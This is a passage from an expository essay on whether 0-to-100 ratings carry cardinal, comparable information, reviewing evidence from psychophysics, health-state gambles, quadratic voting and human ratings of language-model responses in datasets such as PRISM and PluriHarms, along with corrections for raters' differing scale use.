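Plant objects to the comparison with loudness. Researchers in those experiments observe a physical sound and a person's report of it, but not the experience in between. If the relationship between sound and report is logarithmic, the curve could come from hearing or from reporting. The usual interpretation is that hearing is logarithmic, but this assumes that people report their experiences linearly, so it can't be evidence that they don't. According to a published reply to Wodak, the shape also depends on how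 many answers people can choose from. With about 50 categories, reports of loudness are roughly logarithmic, but with fewer than ten they are linear. A 0-to-100 scale could produce either shape, depending on how much a person rounds.

Plant reviews three studies that provide some direct evidence for linearity. The economist Andrew Oswald asked people to mark how tall they were for their gender on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then had them measured. The correlation was 0.8, and the relationship was practically a straight line. Height is a rare case where ratings can be checked against a true value, but it may also be an easy one to rate. People know their height in centimetres or inches, which are equal steps, but have no comparable unit for happiness or the quality of a poem.

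In a study by Bernard van Praag, people placed six labels, from "very bad" to "very good", on a scale from 1 to 1,000 and spaced them roughly evenly. They might have done this only because people like to spread labels evenly across a page. Wodak cites a review of pain measurement that found that common words for pain are not equally spaced.

The last study, by Alan Krueger and David Schkade, asked people about their feelings twice, one week apart. The answers changed by about the same amount whether people were happy or unhappy. Plant argues that this fits a linear scale, because if someone at 10 were a thousand times happier than someone at 7, an ordinary change in mood would hardly change the rating of the person at 10. A logarithmic scale would also produce constant changes if happier people had proportionally larger mood swings, but those swings would have to be a thousand times larger,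 and nothing like that is apparent in everyday life. This seems like a good argument against an extreme logarithmic scale, but a much weaker one against a mildly curved scale, because moderately larger swings among happy people would be hard to notice.

### Gambles

Health economists compare ratings with choices under risk by using the standard gamble, which applies the holiday lottery method to states of health. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of two cancer operations, describes a typical procedure. Patients first mark a state of health on a visual analogue scale. They then choose between living in that state for certain and taking a gamble that gives perfect health with probability p and death within a week with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until the patient can't decide, and that p is the state's utility on a scale where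 death is 0 and perfect health is 1.

The resulting utilities are usually higher than the ratings. Researchers often convert one into the other with a power curve, such as the one in *Cost effectiveness of outpatient treatment for febrile neutropaenia in adult cancer patients*, where 77 patients in Toronto rated four ways of treating a complication of chemotherapy. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, the formula is

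gamble utility = 1 − (1 − rating)^1.61.

| Rating | Gamble utility, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 56 |
| 50 | 67 |
| 80 | 93 |
| 90 | 98 |

The step from 40 to 50 is worth 11 points of gamble utility, while the step from 80 to 90 is worth only 5. If this curve is right, the ratings are not expected utilities. But the exponent came from earlier research, so the Toronto study didn't test it. *Mapping between Visual Analogue Scale and Standard Gamble data* (Stevens, McCabe and Brazier, 2006) tested a power curve on a British survey of health states. The curve's predictions missed the gamble utilities by an average of 13.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, while those of a cubic curve missed by only 2.5. Ratings and gamble utilities were therefore closely related in that survey, but the standard formula would have got many of the values wrong.

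As with the rating of Bangkok, the curve could come from how people report their values or from a dislike of risk. In symbols, if v is how strongly a person values a state and u is its expected utility, then

rating = f(v) and u = g(v),

where f is the reporting function and g depends on the person's attitude to risk. Comparing ratings with gambles reveals only the combined effect of f and g. Economists who convert ratings into utilities generally assume that f is a straight line, so that the whole curve comes from g. Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee, in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*, explain that this link between value and utility appears to justify the conversion. But they also note that the ratings depend on context, which casts doubt on whether they measure v at all. Judgements of differences could help here, because they provide an estimate of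 v that involves neither a rating nor a gamble.

The gambles can also give misleading utilities, because the calculation assumes that people weigh probabilities as expected-utility theory requires. Someone with a mildly sore knee may refuse even a tiny chance of death because the word "death" frightens them, and the method will then score life with the sore knee as almost perfect health.

Many health economists prefer gambles and other choices to ratings. Åström, Lwin and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*, reviewed 308 articles and found that the most common criticism of the visual analogue scale was that it involves no risk or trade-off. Of the 14 articles that used the scale for economic evaluation, 13 used its scores as utilities to calculate quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the person's health). Parkin and Devlin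 defend the scale, arguing that economic evaluation doesn't have to rest on any particular theory of utility, so researchers should choose the method that performs best in practice.

That position is reasonable if the aim is to find out how good people think a state is, but it is harder to defend when the decision itself involves risk. If the Toronto curve applied to the two models in the earlier table, model A (50 on both prompts) would score 67 and model B (20 and 75) about 60, so A's lead would grow from 2.5 points to 7.5. There is no reason to expect a curve based on the fear of death to fit chatbot answers, but any dislike of risk would also widen A's lead.

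### Choices between health states

Researchers can also compare ratings with choices that involve no gamble. Krabbe and colleagues did this with 1,775 people in Canada, the UK, the Netherlands and the US. Each person saw ten pairs of imaginary health states, described by features such as mobility and pain. They picked the better state in each pair, then placed both on a visual analogue scale. The researchers used a statistical model similar to Bradley–Terry to calculate values for 400 states from the choices.

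The average ratings and the choice-based values correlated at 0.93, but the relationship was curved. Bad states were further apart in the choice-based values than in the ratings, and fairly good states were closer together. Krabbe and colleagues attribute the curve partly to people's tendency to avoid the ends of the rating scale. The average ratings of all 400 states fell between about 40 and 70.

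The high correlation is less impressive because the tasks weren't independent. People rated each pair of states immediately after choosing between them, and the software required the ratings to agree with the choice. As Krabbe and colleagues acknowledge, the curve shows that at least one of the methods lacks equal steps, but that might be the choices rather than the ratings. People may agree more readily about bad states for reasons that have little to do with how much worse one is than another.

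Still, the choices and the gambles both make a point near the bottom of the health scale worth more than a point near the top. Wodak guesses that the pain scale bends the same way, with steps that get larger toward agony. As explained earlier, this kind of bend leaves model A ahead of model B. But the bend may have a different cause in each case, such as dislike of risk in the gambles, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if all three measured the same thing.

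A more basic problem is that ratings of a health state can depend on which other states people see, as Krabbe and colleagues note, citing two Dutch studies and an Australian one. A state rated 60 in one list might be rated 70 in a list of worse states, so even if the steps within each list are equal, the same number may not mean the same thing in both.

### Paying for stronger opinions

If ratings measure how much people care, they should also predict what people will do. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested this by asking 3,551 US adults about ten policies, such as gun control and a higher minimum wage. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats. The first group rated each policy on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The second gave the same ratings and also said how important each issue was to them personally,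 and the researchers multiplied the two answers. The third used quadratic voting.

In quadratic voting, each person had 100 credits with which to buy votes for or against the ten policies. Buying n votes on a policy cost n² credits, so one vote cost 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and ten cost the whole budget. Each additional vote on the same issue therefore costs more than the last. Suppose each vote on issue k is worth w_k to someone who spends the whole budget. Ignoring the need for whole votes, they get the most value by buying

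votes on issue k = 10 × w_k / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀²).

The votes are then proportional to how much the person cares about each issue, which a seven-point rating doesn't guarantee. The argument assumes that people treat survey votes as if they had an effect, though these votes had none.

After giving their opinions, people could promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group for or against gun control or immigration. (Funding rules later prevented the researchers from passing the money on, but nobody knew this when they chose.) Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also raise or lower a payment to a stranger after learning which groups that person had supported.

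Ratings predicted donations fairly well. People who strongly supported or opposed gun control promised more money to their side than people with milder opinions. But quadratic votes did better. For the gun groups, the difference in donations between people with the lowest and highest answers was 0.59 standard deviations larger with votes than with ratings. For the four later measures, the estimated differences were at least twice as large with votes, although the smaller sample made them less certain. The question about personal importance increased these four estimates by at most half, and none of the increases was statistically clear.

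Part of the advantage could arise because the researchers compared the lowest answer with the highest. Far fewer people choose an extreme answer when it uses up half their budget, and those who do are likely to care unusually strongly. If this were the whole explanation, the estimates would also have become less precise, but Cavaillé and colleagues report similar standard errors for all three formats.

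The votes probably helped because so many people had given the most extreme rating. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women, for example, so the ratings barely distinguished women from men. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. Party loyalty may contribute to the extreme ratings, since people in an ordinary survey can agree strongly with their party without giving anything up. A 0-to-100 scale would offer more options than seven categories, but the experiment didn't include one, and people who want to show loyalty could still answer 100.

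Behaviour is an imperfect standard too. A rich person may donate more than a poor one who cares just as much, and someone who thinks letters are useless won't write to a senator. Random assignment makes the comparison between formats fair, but it doesn't make donations a measure of how much people care. The results also show only that people who cast more votes tended to do more, not that the steps between votes are equal.

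A fixed budget does not make people comparable either. Someone who cares deeply about all ten issues has the same 100 credits as someone who cares slightly about all ten, and by the formula above both would buy about 3.2 votes on each issue.

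## Feedback data: people's 0-to-100 ratings of language-model responses

Most of the evidence so far comes from ratings of politicians, pictures and states of health. Language models' responses have one advantage as test material, which is that two models sometimes produce identical text, so researchers can check whether a person gives it the same score both times.

### How PRISM collected its ratings

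In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the main public collection of such ratings. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them filled in a survey, and 1,396 then talked to language models. The 21 models used in the study produced 68,371 responses that participants rated.

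Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that divides people in their community. The person wrote an opening message, and up to four randomly chosen models answered it on one screen. The person rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed it. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each turn, which the person rated in the same way. The researchers gave no guidance on what makes a response good.

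In their opening ratings, people were therefore also choosing which model to talk to next. Raising the winner's score from 70 to 90 didn't change which model that was, so people had a reason to get their favourite right but no particular reason to report how far ahead it was. Even the top score may sometimes be misleading, since Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some people gave it to a bad model because an offensive one seemed more interesting to talk to.

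They chose a cardinal scale to encourage subjective judgements, to record how strongly people prefer one response to another, and to let researchers compare cardinal with ordinal data, since ratings can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse. They concede that a slider demands more thought, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that the scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. In an appendix they add that, in hindsight, it might have been smarter to make people rank the responses, to collect both ratings and rankings, or to ask what people would pay.

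Ratings can be converted into rankings, but this doesn't show that the distances between ratings contain real information. A ranking with random distances added could be converted back just as easily. Whether the distances in PRISM's ratings contain information depends partly on how consistently people place the slider.

### Where the scores fall

The scores have spikes at 1, 50 and 100 and a smooth distribution in between. The two outer spikes come from people who pushed the slider to one end. The slider started at 50, so Kirk and colleagues attribute the middle spike to people who didn't move it. They think the rest is smooth because the slider didn't show people the number they were choosing. That fits Matejka and colleagues' slider experiment, where displaying the value was enough to produce spikes at round numbers.

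Kirk and colleagues show the spikes in a chart, but their appendix on scores doesn't include a count of the ratings at each spike. The data are public, so these would be easy to count. The number of 50s matters most, because a 50 could be a rating from someone who found a response mediocre or a missing answer from someone who skipped the slider. A slider with no handle until the first click would have distinguished the two.

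In the opening turn, most people used more than half of the scale, and scores centred near or slightly above the midpoint. Scores were higher and closer together in later turns, as expected, since people were then comparing two responses from the model they liked best.

### One person, identical responses

Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person rated identical responses to the same prompt, usually because two related models, such as Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, had produced the same text. The median gap between the scores was 1 point, and a few large gaps raised the average to 5.8. One person scored three copies of a greeting 97, 93 and 97. When different people rated an identical exchange, the average range was 35.4 points. Eight people who typed "hello" and got the same reply gave it scores from 21 to 100.

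A median gap of 1 is impressively small, but the copies usually appeared on the same screen, where an attentive person could notice that they were identical and line up the sliders. These cases therefore show how precisely people can place a slider, but not whether they would give the same response the same score a week later.

Based on this evidence, Kirk and colleagues recommend counting two responses as tied unless their scores differ by more than a margin of 5 to 10 points. The margin works like the discrimination threshold described earlier, except that it is the same for everyone. Five looks a little low, because about a quarter of the pairs of identical responses had a larger gap and would have produced a false winner. They call the choice "quite arbitrary". When they varied the margin, the best and worst models kept their ranks, but the order in the middle changed.

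### Mean ratings and first choices

Kirk and colleagues ran a thought experiment on their data to find out how much it matters whose feedback developers use. They let a small sample of participants pick one model for everybody, then measured in two ways how well that model suited various groups.

The mean rating is the average score people gave a model in opening turns. Kirk and colleagues note that it relies on the assumption that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Because the software picked models at random, differences in raters' offsets (how high or low they tend to score) should roughly cancel, but raters with steeper slopes (whose scores change more for the same change in utility) still count for more in the average.

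A model's share of first choices is the proportion of the conversations it appeared in where it got the top score. This depends only on the order of each person's scores, so differences in how people use the scale don't affect it. But a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one, and a model can come first because the other responses were poor.

Mean ratings and shares of first choices can rank models differently. Suppose nine people rate model A 70 and model B 68, while a tenth rates A 10 and B 80. A gets 90% of first choices, but B has the higher mean, 69.2 against 64. Preferring B because of its mean requires accepting that the tenth person's 70-point gap outweighs the other nine people's 2-point gaps combined.

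In PRISM, both measures gave similar results. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model, and samples drawn from one group, such as men, tended to pick models that suited other people less well. No model got more than 45% of first choices in the US sample. Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models by several rules, including average scores and shares of pairwise wins. The rankings had correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.8 to 1, where 0.8 means that two rankings put 90% of pairs of models in the same order.

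A developer who wants to find the best and worst of these models can therefore worry less about whether the ratings are cardinal. But the agreement between the two measures isn't evidence that they are. Both measures use the same scores, and a result that depends only on the order of those scores can't show whether the distances between them are meaningful.

### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings in the same data don't reflect preferences at all. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues had little connection with their earlier answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever stands out, and from measurement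 artifacts, such as a score for a response that the person didn't read.

To look for inconsistency, they used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They did this for PRISM and for PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

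Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, but I would give this figure little weight because it is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. It seems to come from a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. If that check matched only the prompts, most of its pairs may be different answers to the same prompt, which people ought to score differently. PRISM contains 42,306 pairs of rival opening answers, which is close to the size of that pool. The rate of inconsistency also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which would be odd if it measured confusion about similar content.

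Their closest analysis covers 44 cases in which the person, prompt, response and model were all the same but the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points, but this can't be taken as the usual size of the noise because the analysis excluded smaller gaps. By coincidence, Kirk and colleagues also had 44 repeated cases, but they included every repeat they found, however small the gap.

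| Ghafouri and colleagues' label | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 91, 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a remark about leading an insurrection | 63, 85 |

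Ghafouri and colleagues relied on judgement to assign the labels, asking, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but this is partly because the type of content helped determine the label. They acknowledge that they are interpreting the ratings and can't observe what people were thinking.

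Some of these cases may reflect a slider that nobody moved. Four of the seven examples printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, the value the software records when the slider is left alone. The paper describes the ratings as coming from different occasions, but some may come from a single screen. After the opening turn, PRISM offers two responses from one model, and if they are identical, a person could easily rate one and ignore the other. In one example, somebody thanks the model for its advice, and the same long reply about investing gets both 100 and 50. Anyone with the data could test this explanation by checking how many of the 44 pairs come from the same turn.

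### Harm ratings and the 18.6% result

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar ones, rated by up to 100 people. They judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. For these pairs, 70.8% of the rating gaps were at most 15 points, which they called consistent, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points (marginally inconsistent), and 16.7% were more than 30 points (strongly inconsistent). In each of the other four pairs, they considered one prompt clearly more harmful, but people rated that prompt more than 15 points below the milder one in 7.9% of cases.

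| Pair with the same request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues highlight the reactor pair, in which one person gave 100 to one wording and 0 to the other. But the two prompts are probably not equivalent. One asks how to override the control systems and ignore the alarms, and the other for a plan to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. As a group, the raters found the second 15 points less harmful, perhaps because it sounds more like reckless engineering than sabotage.

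The app pair is better evidence of unstable ratings. Its averages are almost equal, yet more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, some up and some down. These changes largely cancel out in an average of many people's ratings, but they would distort a dataset with one rating per prompt much more.

For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

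inconsistency ratio = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (expected variance of equally many of that person's ratings, drawn at random).

A ratio of 1 means that the person rates prompts on one theme no more alike than prompts in general. Most people had a ratio below 1. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half, with the lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average, and the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with a person's average harm rating.

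Ghafouri and colleagues write in their summary that removing inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by about 13 points and reverses the majority's classification of 18.6% of prompts as harmful or harmless. But the 13 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the consistent and inconsistent raters. If the two groups are equally large, removing the inconsistent raters shifts the overall mean by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

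The 18.6% is harder to trace. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm was above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% combines both sets of changes, the dataset has about 150 prompts, and excluding the inconsistent raters changes the verdict on about 11% of them. Some verdicts near the cutoff would also change if the raters were split at random, so the effect of inconsistency may be smaller still.

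A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. For example, five prompts about self-harm might range from a question about warning signs to a request for instructions. Someone who rates all five 100 has no variance within the theme and counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who thinks about each and answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100 counts as less consistent. People who give the top score to everything on a grave subject will therefore tend to have both low ratios and high harm ratings, which could explain much of the correlation. The simulation shows that a developer who filters raters this way ends up with stricter verdicts, but not that the excluded people lacked real preferences.

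### Absent preferences or an imprecise scale

When someone gives similar things very different scores, they may have no preference between them, or they may have a preference but no fixed idea of what a 70 means. Researchers could test this by having the same people rate and compare the same responses twice, some weeks apart. People with a preference but a vague scale should choose the same response both times even if its score changes, while people without a preference should be as unreliable in their choices as in their scores. Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms includes repeated choices of this kind.

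An unmarked slider could easily turn a 60 in one conversation into a 70 in another, particularly if the rival responses were worse, but it can't plausibly turn a 10 into a 100. An untouched slider, inattention or indifference seems a more likely cause of gaps that large. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check and still skim a greeting.

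Indifference is also information about a rater's preferences and shouldn't be dismissed as noise. If a person doesn't care how a chatbot says hello, it is a mistake to treat their ratings of 100 and 10 as strong feelings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge", and asking simply whether generic content is acceptable or unacceptable.

For a developer who only needs average ratings, the cause of the inconsistency matters less than whether it shifts most ratings in the same direction. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random errors on the average, but not the effect of a wording that makes most people more lenient, as may have happened with the reactor prompts.

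Ghafouri and colleagues also propose a cheap check, which is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. This would let developers estimate how much a person's scores vary over time, which PRISM's side-by-side duplicates can't do. It wouldn't show whether raters are judging the same quality, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can both be consistent.

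### The same responses, read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had outsiders re-rate part of PRISM. They took 100 pairs of responses from the conversations with no set topic and randomly assigned people in the US to read them or hear them in a computer-generated voice. The 94 people who remained after exclusions each rated up to 20 pairs. For each pair, they rated one response after the other on a slider that hid the number, as in PRISM, and then chose a winner or a tie. Every response got about nine ratings in each format.

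Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. For a single rating, it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio; for the average of about nine ratings, it was 0.74 and 0.81. So roughly three quarters of the variation in single text ratings came from the raters' habits and tastes or from chance. PRISM normally has only one rating per response, from the person who wrote the prompt. That rating may accurately record what this person thought but poorly predict what anyone else would think.

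When readers named a winner, their two scores differed by 41.7 points on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. When people declared a tie, the average gap was between 3 and 4 points in both formats, which makes a tie margin of 5 to 10 points seem sensible. The two larger figures are averages, so people may well have named winners at much smaller gaps, although Broukhim and colleagues call these figures decision thresholds. A 35-point lead was below the average winning gap for readers but above it for listeners. Either speech made the responses seem more alike, or listeners used a smaller gap in scores for the same perceived difference.

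The level of the ratings also changed. Readers' scores were on average within half a point of the original PRISM scores, while listeners' scores were about 7 points higher. The format affected the ratings even though the content was the same, as it did with sliders and text boxes in Simas's survey.

Readers and listeners also disagreed about which response was better. The same response had the higher average rating in both groups in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would produce, although agreement was higher where the rating gaps were large. Some disagreement is inevitable with nine raters per response. If the reliabilities above also applied to the gap between two paired responses, and errors followed a bell curve, random error alone would reduce agreement to about 78%. The gaps are probably less reliable than that, so random error may also explain part of the difference between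 78% and 53%.

The winner changed in 68% of the pairs whose prompt made sense only given the earlier conversation, and in 35% of the others. A change in how people used the slider is unlikely to explain that difference, so hearing a response probably changed how good people thought it was, as well as the number they gave it.

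## Differences between people: whether two raters' numbers can be compared

Suppose three people rate responses A and B. B has the higher mean on the raw ratings, but A has the higher mean if a researcher first rescales each person's ratings so that the lower one becomes 0 and the higher one 100.

| | A, raw | B, raw | A, stretched | B, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 55 | 45 | 100 | 0 |
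| Second rater | 55 | 45 | 100 | 0 |
| Third rater | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| **Mean** | **40** | **60** | **67** | **33** |

If the third person's ratings are 80 points apart because they care far more about the difference than the other two do, the raw means are about right. If all three care equally and the first two just stay near the middle of the scale, the stretched means are right. Both explanations fit the six ratings, so a researcher needs other information about the raters to choose between them.

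### How much people differ

Wilcox, Sigelman and Cook (1989) studied how people rated social groups on the feeling thermometer in the 1984 American election study. Some respondents gave warmer ratings to groups in general, and some used a wider range of temperatures. Their opinions of the groups explained part of these differences, but other characteristics also predicted them. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that researchers studying supporters of conservative groups should probably adjust the ratings, while those studying liberal groups might not need to.

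Ratings of social groups can't fully separate how people use the scale from what they think of the groups, because someone who rates every group at 80 may simply like everybody. To address this, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, used calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate things such as the darkness of a circle on the same 0-to-100 slider they used to rate their own lives. People who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to report higher wellbeing, and people who spread out their answers to one set of questions tended to spread out their answers to the other. Being happier is unlikely to make someone rate a circle as darker, so some of the differences in reported wellbeing probably come from how people use the slider.

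Apart from random errors, each person's calibration answers were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's. Benjamin and colleagues could therefore describe a person's rating habits with two numbers, a "shifter" (the rater's offset) and a "stretcher" (the rater's slope). When they retested people, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variation in the shifter and nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher had persisted. How much of the scale someone uses seems to be a more lasting habit than how high they rate.

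Correcting for differences in how people use the scale and for random errors cut the variation in wellbeing between people by more than half. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction was related to demographic characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety, because people used the scale more alike around the average rating for life satisfaction than around the average for anxiety. On calibration questions that averaged near 70 overall, many demographic groups also averaged near 70, but on questions that averaged near 55, the groups' averages diverged. Adding the same number of points to all of a group's ratings would therefore be wrong for at least some questions.

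General habits accounted for about three fifths of the differences in how people used the scale. The rest depended on what they were rating, so asking people who rate chatbots about circles would correct for only part of the differences.

People may also disagree about what the ends of a scale mean. The Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit that studies wellbeing, asked 128 people in the UK about this in a pilot survey, *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (2023). For 34%, a life satisfaction of 10 out of 10 meant the most satisfied any human could possibly be, while for 42% it meant the most satisfied they thought they could personally become. Only 70% chose matching definitions for the top and the bottom. These differences are a problem for Plant's suggestion that people settle on the same realistic limits, though the Institute notes that some respondents may not have thought about the ends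 until they were asked. Average satisfaction was similar under the two most common definitions, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

The survey also asked what height people would rate 0, 5 and 10. The average answers were 138, 169 and 197 centimetres, but individual answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 19 centimetres for 0 and 17 for 10. Tall people didn't appear to give greater heights than short people did, and the answers about income and number of friends showed a similar pattern. The Institute sees this as tentative evidence for comparability. If people's end points are unrelated to their own height, the differences between those end points are noise, and the average ratings of tall and short people can still be compared.

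Plant argues that large systematic differences in how people use rating scales are unlikely. If they were common, countries would often rank in a strange order on average life satisfaction, but the averages are about 7.5 out of 10 in Scandinavian countries and 2.4 in Afghanistan. He also cites a YouGov survey in which people gave broadly similar numbers to words such as "bad" and "fantastic", though he notes that results for a whole sample can hide individuals who put every word near the middle. These are good reasons to doubt that a 3 in one country means the same as an 8 in another, but they don't rule out differences of five or ten points on a 0-to-100 scale. Differences of that size could easily change which of two language models scores higher if different people rated each one.

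### Common corrections and their assumptions

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts each rater's mean from their ratings. This removes differences in offset but, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, not differences in how much of the scale people use. In the opening example, all three raters have a mean of 50, so centring leaves the differences between them unchanged. Centring also assumes that the responses each person saw were equally good on average. If one person talked to the four best models and another to the four worst, both sets of ratings would average 0 after centring, and the best models would look no better than the worst.

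Standardizing also divides the centred ratings by the rater's standard deviation. The resulting z-scores have the same mean and spread for everyone, which is correct only if people's evaluations really have the same mean and spread. If one person rates three responses 70, 71 and 72, and another rates them 10, 50 and 90, their z-scores are identical. If the first person hardly cared which response they got, standardizing hides this and gives them as much influence as someone with strong preferences. Benjamin and colleagues also object that the method doesn't distinguish differences in scale use from real differences in people's answers.

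Range stretching, the method in the opening table, assumes that the best response each person saw was worth the same to all of them, and likewise the worst. It is also fragile because it sets each person's scale using only their highest and lowest ratings. Ratings of 40, 50 and 60 become 0, 50 and 100. If the same person accidentally leaves the slider at 0 for a fourth response, the first three become 67, 83 and 100, and the gap between the first and third shrinks from 100 points to 33.

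When each rater has scored only two responses, standardizing and range stretching both turn the ratings into a vote. Each rater's favourite gets the same high number and the other response gets the same low number, however far apart the original ratings were. In the opening example, response A wins because two of the three raters prefer it.

Shared reference items add information. Suppose all three people also rate a poor reference response and a good one, and the researcher rescales each person's ratings so that the references become 0 and 100. If the first two people rated the references 40 and 60, their 55 for A becomes 75 and their 45 for B becomes 25. If the third rated the references 0 and 100, their ratings stay at 10 and 90. A then wins on average, 53 to 47. But if all three rated the references 0 and 100, no ratings would change and B would win. Reference items can therefore support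 either explanation of the third person's 80-point gap, whereas range stretching always assumes the same one.

The Happier Lives Institute describes two assumptions behind this method. The first is that the reference items mean the same to everyone, which nobody can test directly. For some purposes, it is enough that any differences in interpretation are unrelated to the characteristics under study. The second is that each person uses the scale the same way for the reference items as for everything else. Someone who carefully rates a pair of sample answers and then rushes through the real ones would violate this assumption.

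Wellbeing researchers often use vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people, as reference items. Plant discusses one about John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems, enough money to get by, and grandchildren who visit regularly. About 30% of Germans rated him satisfied or very satisfied with his life, and about 20% rated him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Plant thinks the two groups may have disagreed about John's life, not just about the scale. A correction based on this vignette would treat the whole disagreement as a difference in scale use and remove it.

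Researchers can at least check whether people rank the reference items in the same order. In the Institute's pilot, 50 of 64 people put vignettes from an earlier study in the intended order, and all 64 people who saw a new set did so. The new vignettes described the imaginary people's feelings in more detail, which left less to guess. People who rank the items differently must place at least some of them at different levels, but people who agree on the order may do so too. A developer could apply the same check to reference responses and drop any that raters rank differently.

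Plant stresses that corrections from vignettes have been small. In one study, women reported slightly higher life satisfaction than men (2.95 against 2.93), and correction put women slightly lower (2.91 against 2.93). In another, correction moved Denmark from first to third among a group of European countries, but the average country moved by only about 0.2 on a five-point scale. As he says, that is too little to affect the contrast between Denmark and Rwanda. But it equals about 5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, which would matter if Danes rated one version of a model and Italians the other.

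### A separate line for each PRISM rater

PRISM has no shared reference responses, so *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses a reward model's predictions as the common reference. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, a method with three steps.

First, Raj trained one reward model on 26,876 preference pairs from PRISM. It predicts a single reward for each response, whoever is rating it. He then took the 1,394 people with at least six ratings and fitted a straight line for each of them:

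score = slope × predicted reward + offset + error.

A rater who gives high scores to everything gets a high offset, and one whose scores rise steeply with the predicted reward gets a large slope.

A line fitted to six ratings can be badly wrong by chance, so the last step moves each person's slope and offset toward the average for all raters. For either number,

corrected estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average,

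where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the error variance of this person's estimate. For offsets in PRISM, Raj estimated τ² at 115.7 and the typical error in a single score at 23.5 points, which makes V roughly 23.5² divided by the number of ratings. The weight ω is then about 0.56 for someone with six ratings and 0.91 for someone with 48. If a person seems to score 20 points higher than average, their estimated offset is 11 points above average with six ratings and 18 with 48.

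To test the method, Raj repeatedly fitted each person's line to four fifths of their ratings and predicted the rest.

| Method | Typical error on held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.1 |
| One line for everybody | 25.5 |
| Separate lines, no shrinkage | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

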